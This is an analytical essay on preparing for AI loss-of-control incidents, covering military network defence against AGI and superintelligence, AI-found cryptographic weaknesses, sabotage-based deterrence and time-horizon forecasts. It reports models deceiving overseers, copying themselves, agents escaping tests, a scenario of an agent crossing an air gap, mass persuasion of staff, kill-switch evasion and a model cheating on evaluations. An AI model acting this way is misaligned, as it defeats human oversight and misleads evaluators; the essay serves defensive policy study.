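*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, July 2025) divided the work of preparing between governments and AI companies. Governments would agree with developers on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, track large computing resources, protect whistleblowers and consider making companies report incidents. Developers would write rules for raising the alarm, rehearse them and prepare containment measures they could use quickly. Both would coordinate with other countries. The study found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.

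Stix and colleagues list California's SB 53 and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act among the recent legal frameworks that address loss of control. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and protects employees who raise concerns. Loss of control is hard to define, however. In September 2025, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill that lists loss-of-control scenarios. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the list includes an AI that behaves contrary to human instruction, which could describe many ordinary software faults.

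In October 2026, the US standards agency NIST, the civilian cyber agency CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents involving rogue AI agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, which makes them the closest thing to an official American procedure for such an emergency. AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI are also reportedly making contingency plans and running scenarios about a runaway AI (Tom's Hardware, *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*).

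It remains much less clear who could order a shutdown and how they would carry it out. CNAS (2025) found that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan was a high-level blueprint that left questions about legal authority and implementation open. Almost a year later, Colgan and colleagues found that proposals still focused mainly on who should decide to stop an AI, with too little attention to how anyone would do it.

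China has also made preparations. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025. The guide is for civilian services, so it offers little evidence of what the People's Liberation Army would do. But it means both governments have civilian bodies working on AI emergencies, which could be a starting point for the back channel that RAND's participants wanted.

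Chatham House, a British research institute, recommends that international organisations prepare crisis procedures they can use without waiting for states to negotiate. It suggests the UN's technology office could write one for cross-border AI incidents. Such a procedure could help governments share warnings, but it would be less useful for military networks, because a government would have to reveal which of its systems had failed, possibly to the country it suspected of attacking them.

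## Whether these defences hold against AGI and superintelligence

Zero trust, air gaps and shutdown procedures are based on experience with human attackers and ordinary software. Engineers know roughly what a hacker can do, what a hacking team costs and what its government fears. Some of that knowledge would not apply to an AGI, and none of it might apply to a superintelligence. Nobody has tested a military network against either, so most of the debate is about which assumptions would fail. Encryption is the exception because there is some evidence to go on. Since July 2026, researchers have used AI to find real weaknesses in it.

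### The Los Alamos warning

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (November 2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, argue that the defences the United States has already planned and funded can't keep it safe from powerful AI. They describe a rogue AI as a new class of threat actor. In their view, military doctrine misses this threat because it covers hostile states and groups but always assumes that the enemy is human. A rogue AI could combine human or superhuman ability with the speed and scale of software, and its motives might be unlike any human's.

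In separate experiments, models have deceived the people overseeing them, argued more persuasively than people, and carried out parts of the work of copying themselves to new computers. No experiment has shown one system doing all of this against a prepared opponent.

They also describe four ways in which deterrence could fail. A weapon developed with AI might leave the United States unable to strike back. The victim of an attack might not be able to prove who was responsible. A small clash might become a major war before leaders could stop it, partly because nobody knows which attacks on AI data centres a government would treat as acts of war. Finally, a rogue AI might not respond to threats.

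Military equipment changes too slowly to keep up with the danger of a disabling attack. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class will serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead usually take about ten years. Generous and colleagues therefore propose preparing many different ways to retaliate, so that no single breakthrough defeats them all. They admit this could start an arms race.

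Some writers argue that deterrence needs an adversary that notices threats, weighs costs and changes its behaviour, but they also assume that a rogue AI wants to preserve itself, which would give it something to lose. The harder problem is that a threat to delete an AI means little if it has copies that nobody can find. Deterrence might work on a rogue AI confined to one data centre but fail a week later, after the AI has spread.

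The Los Alamos researchers recommend studying rogue AI on an air-gapped machine in realistic conditions, and preparing teams and equipment before an emergency. They also want more secrecy, because developers train models on public text that includes descriptions of how defenders detect misbehaving AI. The researchers compare this to handing an enemy the war plans. But secrecy would also make it harder for civilian companies and allies to defend themselves, since they rely on published methods.

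### Rogue agents that must support themselves

The researchers who defined highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (HACCAs) imagined how a military project might produce a rogue one. In their 2029 scenario, an American intelligence agency tests a prototype on an isolated system and lets it make backup copies of itself. The agent finds a flaw in the software that isolates it and escapes into the agency's classified network. Staff believe they have removed it. Months later, something using the same methods attacks cloud companies in the United States and China, and nobody knows how it crossed the air gap.

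The researchers think early HACCAs would be unlikely to last long after such an escape. An agent would have to obtain its own computing power and money, and would soon stop running if it couldn't. Its aims might also drift as it adapts, so it could lose the purpose that made it dangerous. Its developers would try to regain control or use a kill switch, like the one that stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017. To survive that, the agent would have to lack such a switch, disable it, or have developers who refused to use it.

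The July 2026 breakout by OpenAI's models doesn't contradict this, because getting into another company's systems is a different skill from surviving there for months while people search for the intruder.

If some agents did manage to support themselves, police and security companies might still keep their numbers down, as they do with cybercriminals. The researchers call this the "roaches of the internet" scenario. The problem could get much worse if AI learned to improve itself without the huge computing resources that training now requires. A rogue agent might also offer corrupt officials or an isolated state money in return for protection, as online scam centres do with militias in Myanmar. That would take diplomatic skill far beyond what an AI needs to qualify as a HACCA, and the researchers consider it highly speculative.

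A rogue agent built for military use would be more dangerous because it might keep following its old orders. If it was built to cripple a particular country, it could keep trying after the war ended. A kill switch is the obvious precaution, but an enemy who discovered it could turn the agent off in battle, and one who got into the control channel might turn the agent against its owners. Armed forces therefore have a reason to omit such controls, even from the weapons that most need them.

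### Six assumptions

Ordinary network defence rests on at least six assumptions about the attacker and the network. The table gives a judgement on each.

| Assumption | Against AGI | Against ASI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers are few and costly | Fails if the attacker has enough chips, since it can copy a skilled agent in minutes | Fails; a single system might outdo any number of human experts |
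| Layers fail independently | Weaker, because one agent can search every layer for a shared flaw | Probably fails for layers that share software, suppliers or staff |
| Encryption holds | Probably true of well-studied systems, less certain for new ones | Unknown for most systems |
| Isolation isolates | Mostly true of an AI outside; no help if staff install the AI inside | Doubtful wherever people, updates or data cross the gap |
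| Operators can't be talked round | Weaker, because an AI can work on every employee at once | Probably fails wherever one person can grant what the AI wants |
| Attackers fear retaliation | True of a state that controls its AI; doubtful for a rogue | Unknown, because nobody knows what it would value |

Generous and colleagues use code-breaking to show how costs might change. Suppose six mathematicians earn $20,000 a month each and, working very efficiently, produce one promising idea a year for factoring large numbers. (RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on factoring being hard.) The idea costs $1.44 million. AI agents can generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, each costs 30 cents, and

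1,440,000 / 0.30 = 4,800,000.

An AI's idea could be almost five million times less likely to work than the mathematicians' idea and still be equally good value. But even a billion AI ideas won't help if none of them can work.

An attacker saves the most effort when it can check its results in private, as it can when breaking a code or looking for flaws in a copy of a program. On a live network, each failed attempt may alert the defenders. An armed force is therefore most exposed where the enemy can get a copy of the force's software or equipment, such as a commercial program or a captured radio, and less exposed where the enemy can test an attack only on the live system.

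A weakness that layered defences share can defeat all of them. Human attackers often miss such a weakness because the person who understands the mail filter doesn't understand the guard between networks. An AGI would understand both, so it would be less likely to miss the weakness.

An isolated network has no cable to the outside, and no AI can send a signal through a cable that doesn't exist, however intelligent it is. But the Pentagon plans to put commercial models on its classified networks, SIPR and JWICS. If one of those models is the adversary, isolation won't keep it out, because staff will have installed it inside the network.

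As for persuasion, Generous and colleagues cite a controversial Swiss study in which AI changed strongly held opinions about 15 percent of the time, far more often than people did. The study took place on Reddit, and changing somebody's mind in an online argument is easier than getting a sergeant to break a security rule. But an AI could approach everyone on a base. If one person in 1,000 would give in, the chance that at least one of 5,000 staff does is

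1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 0.993, or more than 99 percent.

Nuclear forces have long required two people to act together for the most dangerous steps. If the 5,000 staff worked in 2,500 fixed pairs and each person decided independently, the chance that both members of a given pair would give in would fall to about 0.25 percent. But the same forged order might fool both members, so each should check it by a different route.

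### What AI has done to encryption

Encryption keeps secret traffic unreadable on shared cables, and digital signatures let a weapon's computer confirm that a software update is genuine. AI systems produced four results against these two kinds of protection in the second half of 2026. Three are public and concern "post-quantum" or otherwise well-known systems, while the fourth is secret.

| Date | Target | What the work weakened | What it left intact |
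| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 28 | HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature system | All three sizes, the smallest most seriously | Every system in use; the two larger sizes were still impractical to attack |
| July 28 | AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data | A test version with fewer rounds of scrambling | Full AES |
| November 30 | Structured lattices, the mathematics behind the main US post-quantum standards | Long-term confidence in that mathematics | The standards themselves, at their present sizes |
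| December 2 (announcement) | Undisclosed systems "currently in use" | Unknown | The post-quantum standards, which the US government still recommends |

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the HAWK and AES attacks, which researchers found with the Claude Mythos Preview model. The HAWK attack reduced the expected work to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, about 67 million times fewer (The Hacker News, 2026). The model took roughly 60 hours to develop and verify the result. HAWK was still a candidate, so no armed force had to replace anything.

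The November result is mathematically deeper and has less immediate effect. It concerns the problems underlying ML-KEM, the US standard for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, the standard for signatures. A panel of cryptographers examined it in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack needs a large quantum computer, and its running time is roughly

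n^(p(k) × log n),

where n is the size of each structured block, k is the number of blocks and p is a polynomial. If k stays fixed, this grows far more slowly with n than cryptographers had expected. But the standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks, which raises k. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms.

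Anthropic found no better attack that runs on ordinary computers, and no better attack of any kind on unstructured lattices, a less efficient alternative. Some of its other results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. The panel mentions separate work, based on an OpenAI result, that makes attacks by ordinary computers on structured lattices slightly faster in theory. The panel expects the quantum attack to improve too. It recommends using the strongest available settings, combining unrelated systems, and choosing equipment that lets engineers replace its encryption quickly.

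Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised organisations already using NIST's standards to change nothing for now, because a rushed mistake would be a bigger risk. NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it remained confident in the standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster.

The secret discoveries may matter more to armed forces. On December 2, US agencies said AI companies had told them about findings that affect some cryptography in use but pose no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency also told operators of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption, and to find and remove several unapproved methods. The agency didn't say anyone had broken those methods.

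Experts disagree about what the advice implies. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin also infers that some curves have become too weak. Because the NSA still accepts RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits, he infers that AI has probably made no progress on factoring.

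Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's 2025 guidance already specified the same larger curve and the same RSA keys. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that the agency usually approves only one method in each family, so omitting a method doesn't mean it is insecure. Hurst and Garrett make the stronger argument about the wording, but that doesn't make the curves safe, since the agencies have confirmed that some discovery affects something in use.

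None of the methods on the NSA's removal list had approval for national security systems, so a classified network that followed the rules shouldn't depend on them, though contractors and civilian suppliers might. An adversary can record encrypted traffic now and read it once an attack exists, which matters for secrets that must be kept for 75 years. A June 2026 executive order gave agencies until 2030 to move their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement, until 2031 to move them to post-quantum signatures, and until 2035 to finish the transition. Those deadlines look late if AI keeps finding weaknesses at this rate.

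AI has weakened the assumption that encryption holds but hasn't overturned it. The companies also warned the government, which an enemy's AI programme wouldn't do. Generous and colleagues had argued a year earlier that a lack of public breakthroughs shouldn't reassure anyone, because other countries would hide theirs.

### Is defence against ASI futile?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that an AI produced by runaway self-improvement might be as hard to contain as an adult guarded by three-year-olds. It quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said less intelligent things have no good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

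The full argument for futility is that no defence built by humans will hold against a superintelligence, because people can block only the attacks they can imagine or discover by testing, and a superintelligence would by definition be far better at discovering attacks. It would need to succeed only once, and people might never regain control after it escaped.

Some defences contain no flaw for an ASI to find. A careful child can always avoid losing at noughts and crosses, however intelligent the opponent. In the 1940s the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that a message encrypted with a random, secret key as long as the message, used only once, reveals nothing about its content except its length, so an ASI would have to steal the key to decrypt it.

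A real military network is far more complex than noughts and crosses, with millions of lines of code, hundreds of suppliers and staff who get tired. The argument that defence is futile is therefore persuasive for systems like GenAI.mil or Maven, but much weaker for a small device that engineers can check completely. This is a reason to keep the systems that must never fail as simple as possible, but the replacement for America's old nuclear command system is becoming more complex.

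One reply to the futility argument is that an ASI still needs computers, electricity and time. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on this themselves when they propose tracking AI chips as governments track uranium, because chips are physical objects and most sit in large data centres. This reply holds only if an ASI couldn't redesign itself to run on much less hardware, and if people would notice the danger and agree to switch the machines off before it spread. Neither is proven, and RAND's study of global countermeasures suggests that little would work afterwards.

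Defenders might also have AI of similar ability, and more computing power to run it. But their defence would then depend on a system that is loyal and strong enough to win, as with the hunter-killer AI in RAND's study. A defending ASI would have to wait for people to approve and install its repairs, which Hendrycks and colleagues say can take years in critical infrastructure.

A third possibility is that progress will be gradual enough for defenders to learn from weaker systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that speakers at a September 2025 meeting of about 80 experts expected the relevant abilities to arrive "unevenly and piecemeal". After agents escaped from tests in the summer of 2026, AI companies tightened their controls, which is consistent with this possibility.

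Gradual progress helps only if the failures of weak systems resemble those of strong ones, and if institutions act on the warnings. The Federation of American Scientists found that the US government still had no robust contingency plans. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that if AI does its own research, even a tenfold speed-up could compress ten years of progress into one. Nobody could safely test the later stages repeatedly. How fast defences must develop depends on how soon this might happen, which is a question for forecasters.

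The futility argument depends on an ASI being able to find a usable flaw in any defence, and each reply depends on some limit on the ASI or some competence in its opponents. Nobody has shown which is right. Planners can still favour measures that would work if the replies are even partly true, such as limiting how much computing power a model can reach. These measures would waste some money if no defence can work, but planners who gave up when defence was possible would be defeated by an ASI they might have beaten.

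### Threatening to sabotage a rival's ASI

Because defence against a finished ASI is uncertain, Hendrycks and colleagues want to stop any country from racing to build one. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

A state that built and controlled a superintelligence could dominate its rivals. If it lost control, the superintelligence might kill everyone. Either prospect gives rivals a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. If every government knows this, none should start a project it expects rivals to destroy.

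The attacks would escalate in steps:

1. Spying on developers' messages, staff and buildings.
2. Secret sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training or making its chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Attacks on many data centres, or threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

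Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain these steps to one another so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a general war. They also propose building large data centres far from cities and letting inspectors, possibly AI ones, distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

For MAIM to work, a rival has to find the project, recognise that it is close to ASI and stop it at an acceptable risk. The developer also has to believe all this in advance. The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on recognition, because a missile launch is unmistakable but no agreed test shows that a training run is about to produce an ASI. A government might therefore attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one.

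Critics doubt that leaders would take the risk. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it judged, correctly, that nobody would go to war to prevent it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't do so, which suggests that governments often accept a rival's dangerous weapon rather than start a fight. They may be even more reluctant to fight over a hypothetical weapon.

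Critics also doubt that sabotage would gain much time. A developer can restore a corrupted model from a backup, and AI systems that check training runs will make tampering harder to hide. If each attack delays the developer by only a few months, the attacker has to keep attacking while the developer improves its defences. The developer might also move its computers underground or spread them among civilian sites.

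Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build, could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. That answer is reasonable for today's giant data centres, but it would fail if developers learned to train an ASI with far fewer chips.

MAIM also requires both publicity and secrecy, because a threat deters only if the other side knows about it, but the safest attacks go unnoticed. A developer whose training run is secretly sabotaged might blame a programming error and try again. If the attacker admits responsibility, the victim may feel obliged to respond. Generous and colleagues list attacks on AI data centres among the things that could turn a crisis into a war, and favour international rules about such attacks.

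The proposal creates a problem for defenders of military networks long before anyone builds an ASI. A rival might corrupt an American company's training run just to slow the project down, but the damaged model could still pass its tests and reach GenAI.mil. The Pentagon probably couldn't tell whether the rival had meant to delay an ASI or prepare for war.

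## How forecasts of AI progress shape the threat models

Every threat model assumes something about when the adversary will exist. A planner who expects AI agents to run month-long attacks by 2027 will buy different defences from one who expects them in 2032, even if both agree on what the agents could do. Some writers calculate the date from measurements, while others choose one to fit a story or give none.

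### The dates and their origins

Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory chaired the NATO group that designed the autonomous intelligent cyber-defense agent (AICA). In *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* (2018), he wrote that operating intelligently on a real battlefield was "beyond the current state of AI". He described a battlefield full of intelligent machines in the period 2035 to 2050. A cyber defender would have to run on small, low-power computers and learn from a handful of examples, some of which the enemy had planted to mislead it. In a city, it might face a million connected devices per square kilometre.

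AI has since advanced on some of these problems more than others. Language models can now plan operations with many steps, and the US Army is testing agents on its own network. The computing problem has also eased, since a single gaming graphics card can run models about as good as the best models from six to 12 months earlier. But nobody has publicly shown an agent that keeps learning reliably while an enemy feeds it false data. An armed force may therefore be able to build Kott's agent well before 2035 but still not trust it.

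In Zweibelson's fictional war, OpenAI announces AGI in late 2026, China follows in 2027, and an American AGI takes control of all US defences on May 27, 2030. He doesn't calculate these dates, but he notes how far opinion has moved since a 2014 survey in which 41 percent of experts said AI would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence.

The researchers who defined highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (HACCAs) calculated their range of 2028 to 2030. Section 1535, the legal basis for the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee, calls for forecasts across "multiple time horizons" (several planning periods) but specifies no year.

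| Source | What happens | Date | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kott, 2018 | Intelligent machines, including cyber defenders, fill the battlefield | 2035–2050 | His own vision |
| RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, 2025 | Uncontrolled AI agents attack cities and seize factories | 12 to 18 months ahead, so 2026 | Chosen for the exercise |
| Zweibelson, 2026 | An AGI controls US defences | May 2030 | Fiction |
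| HACCA researchers, 2026 | HACCAs become technically feasible | 2028–2030 | Extrapolation from test results |
| Section 1535, 2025 | The committee forecasts the path to AGI | No year given | Left to the committee, which expires at the end of 2027 |

The date when RAND's exercise was set has arrived. AI agents broke out of tests in 2026, but nothing like the attack in the exercise has happened. The exercise can still be useful because its purpose was to study how officials would respond. But a planner who had treated its date as a forecast would have spent the year preparing for the wrong event.

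### How a doubling time becomes a date

The HACCA estimate relies on a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an AI is expected to succeed with a given reliability. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the AI on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the AI's success rate changes with task length. If the curve falls to 50 percent at tasks that take people eight hours, the AI has a 50 percent horizon of eight hours, though it may need only minutes to do those tasks.

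If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait until it reaches a target is

wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / present horizon).

Going from eight hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes log₂(167/8), or about 4.4, doublings. That is about 31 months if each doubling takes seven months, or about 18 months if each takes four.

Both doubling times come from METR. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave an average of seven months since 2019 and said the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024. After adding and removing tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole period but 130.8 days, or a little over four months, since 2023.

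The HACCA researchers used the slower pace. They set the target at one month of work, which they counted as 192 hours, and started from GPT-5.2's horizon of six hours and 34 minutes on software tasks in December 2025. Reaching the target from there takes 4.9 doublings, which at seven months each gives late 2028. For hacking, they started from the British AI Security Institute's figure of 80 minutes in mid-2025 and used a doubling time of eight months. That takes 7.2 doublings and gives the second quarter of 2030. If a HACCA needed a six-month horizon instead, the range would move to 2030 through early 2032.

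Newer measurements bring the software date much closer. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. In the table, a working week is 40 hours and six months of work is 1,000 hours.

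| Present horizon | Doubling time | Wait for a one-month horizon | Wait for a six-month horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 hours | 7 months | 31 months | 49 months |
| 8 hours | 4 months | 18 months | 28 months |
| 40 hours | 7 months | 14 months | 33 months |
| 40 hours | 4 months | 8 months | 19 months |
| 40 hours | 3.6 months | 7 months | 17 months |

With November 2026 as the starting point, the last row implies that AI will reach a one-month horizon on software tasks in mid-2027, more than a year before the HACCA researchers' date.

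Their hacking estimate may also be too late. At eight months per doubling, a horizon of 80 minutes in mid-2025 would have grown to about three hours by April 2026. But that month the British institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had sometimes finished its 20-hour simulated attack. Results from one practice network aren't enough to establish a horizon, and the model succeeded less than half the time, but the result is hard to reconcile with a three-hour horizon.

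### Errors in the measurements

An error in the starting time horizon affects the forecast date less than an error in the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the date by a little over four months at the latest pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. Using a doubling time of seven months instead nearly doubles the whole wait.

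The measurements have become less precise as models have improved. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks in the suite METR used before November took 16 hours or longer. METR added longer tasks in its update but had to estimate how long people would need for them.

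Cheating causes a larger error. Metavert reports that in June 2026 METR couldn't produce a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. The horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. If horizons double every four months, a one-month horizon would be 16 months away, five months away, or already reached. It isn't obvious which figure a network defender should use, because some of what a tester calls cheating might be useful to an attacker.

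Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier progress less impressive, but it doesn't account for the recent pace, because models passed 30 minutes long ago.

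Specialists have trouble with even short-term forecasts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) revisited a prediction she had made in January. Her median guess for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave only a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40. By early March a new model had already reached roughly 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66, and she thought her forecast seemed too low. November's figure of about a working week is close to the top of her January range.

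The formula also assumes a constant doubling time, which could fail if AI speeds up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a separate METR study, published in November with heavy redactions, which suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Suppose each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months. The wait for a one-month horizon hardly changes, falling from 7.4 months to 7.0. But the total time for infinitely many doublings is

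3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36 months.

The formula then gives an unlimited horizon after three years, which no real system could have. So acceleration has little effect on the estimated date of the first HACCA, but it makes any estimated date for superintelligence depend heavily on an assumption nobody can check.

### From test tasks to a defended network

A computer can check the answers to most of METR's tasks, which also makes it easier to train models to do them. The November update included some tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, as Newsroom America reports.

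Many steps in a network attack are easy to check. A stolen password, for example, either works or doesn't. But an intruder on a military network also has to judge whether an unguarded server is a decoy, whether to stay quiet for another week, and which of a thousand files is worth the risk of copying. It may not find out for months whether it judged correctly, so developers would have trouble training an AI to make such decisions.

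Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found that horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, but were doubling at a similar rate. A HACCA would need to be good enough at every part of its job, including obtaining computing power and staying hidden, so its arrival depends on whichever ability develops last.

Even in software and research, ordinary work may be much harder for AI than the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so AI would reach a given horizon on real work 18 months later than on benchmarks at the latest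 pace, or almost three years later at the older one. Naam also found that the gap was growing. The factor may be quite different for hacking than for work at an AI company, but the comparison is a good reason not to treat the formula's date as the date the capability will arrive in practice.

None of METR's tasks includes an opponent trying to catch the AI. A 50 percent success rate is too low for attack steps that allow only one try, so the relevant time horizon is shorter than the one in the formula.

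However, HACCAs might appear before any model has a one-month horizon, especially if the target networks have weak defences. An attacker who can practise in private may need only an occasional success. A long campaign also doesn't require an equally long horizon. The SolarWinds operation, in which Russian hackers got into US government networks through a software supplier, lasted between nine and 15 months, but an intruder spends much of such a period waiting. Several agents can also divide the work.

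### What national security staff expect

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts from American officials, officers and outside experts. The Institute for Security and Technology sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of the respondents, 87 percent had worked or still worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included former under secretaries and retired generals.

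The survey defined AGI-like systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and ASI-like systems as significantly surpassing humans in all of them. The median best guess for AGI was 2032, and 80 percent of respondents expected it by 2035. The median for ASI was 2038, but 20 respondents said the step from AGI to ASI would never happen.

Respondents gave a median estimate of 33 percent for the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent, and answers clustered at both ends. Some respondents may have been thinking of a brief escape from a test and others of a permanent loss of control, which would explain part of the spread. Thirty-nine percent were confident that reliable warning signs would come before AGI, and 39 percent were sceptical.

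*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that at the launch event, Tkeshelashvili described respondents as "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate, a 33 percent chance, doesn't support that description, because it means the typical respondent thought AI would probably stay under control.

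About a quarter of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 million people before 2050, and most put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. Even so, of the 56 people who estimated both the risk of catastrophe and the highest risk society should accept, 61 percent put the risk at or above their own limit.

The sample is the survey's main weakness. The institute recruited through its own contacts and their suggestions, so people who already worried about AI were probably more likely to take part. All the respondents were based in the United States. The project had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence without broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The forecasting questions may also have been difficult, since 17 people gave early, middle and late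 dates for AI progress that were out of order even when reversed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues kept only the middle dates from those people.

The survey opened just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and closed six days before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It records what a well-informed part of the American security establishment believed in early summer 2026. It is much weaker evidence of when AGI will arrive, since a career in defence doesn't give people special knowledge of AI research.

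### Forecasters who follow AI closely

People who follow AI closely disagree just as much. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel instead expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics.

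The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, giving a median of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on November 27. Erdil also gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029.

Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because software can check a proof. Patel's forecast, like METR's measurements, therefore depends heavily on how far progress on checkable work carries over to other work. If it carries over quickly, the national security respondents' median of 2032 is too late. If it doesn't, AI might prove theorems that no human could and still make poor decisions inside an enemy's network.

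For a network defender, the two forecasts are closer than their headline dates suggest. Patel and Erdil were not forecasting HACCAs, which would only need to match a competent criminal gang rather than the best experts in every field. An AI better than any human expert could presumably hack at least as well as a HACCA, so anyone who accepts Erdil's 20 percent should put the chance of HACCA-level ability before 2029 at at least 20 percent.

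### Two clocks

Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos argue that defence planning has relied on countries developing defences about as fast as science gives adversaries new ways to defeat them. A submarine designed to serve for decades is a sensible purchase if its designers can roughly predict the technology it will face. In their view, AI will give adversaries new ways to defeat defences much faster than countries develop them.

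AI has solved some problems far sooner than earlier rates of progress implied. Between 1994 and 2016, the best predictions of the most complex protein structures improved from about 14 to 32 percent accuracy. At that rate, scientists would have reached the accuracy of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold in the 2070s. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than traditional methods, a gain that would have taken until about 2045 if computers had kept doubling in speed every 18 months.

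These examples show that an analyst in 2015 could have been wrong by decades. They are successes picked in hindsight, so they don't show how often AI speeds up work on a military problem by that much. The researchers propose a large AI facility for defence science at the national laboratories, which would benefit their own employer. But their warning about schedules holds even if AI progresses more slowly than they expect.

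The next table compares some American defence schedules with the time horizon. It counts from December 2026 and uses the end of the year where only a year is available.

| Defence measure | Date | Doublings by then at 7 months | Doublings by then at 3.6 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pentagon reaches its zero-trust target | September 2027 | 1 | 3 |
| Pentagon assesses its major AI systems | January 2028 | 2 | 4 |
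| Most important systems use post-quantum key agreement | 2030 | 7 | 14 |
| First Columbia-class submarine is finished | 2031 | 9 | 17 |
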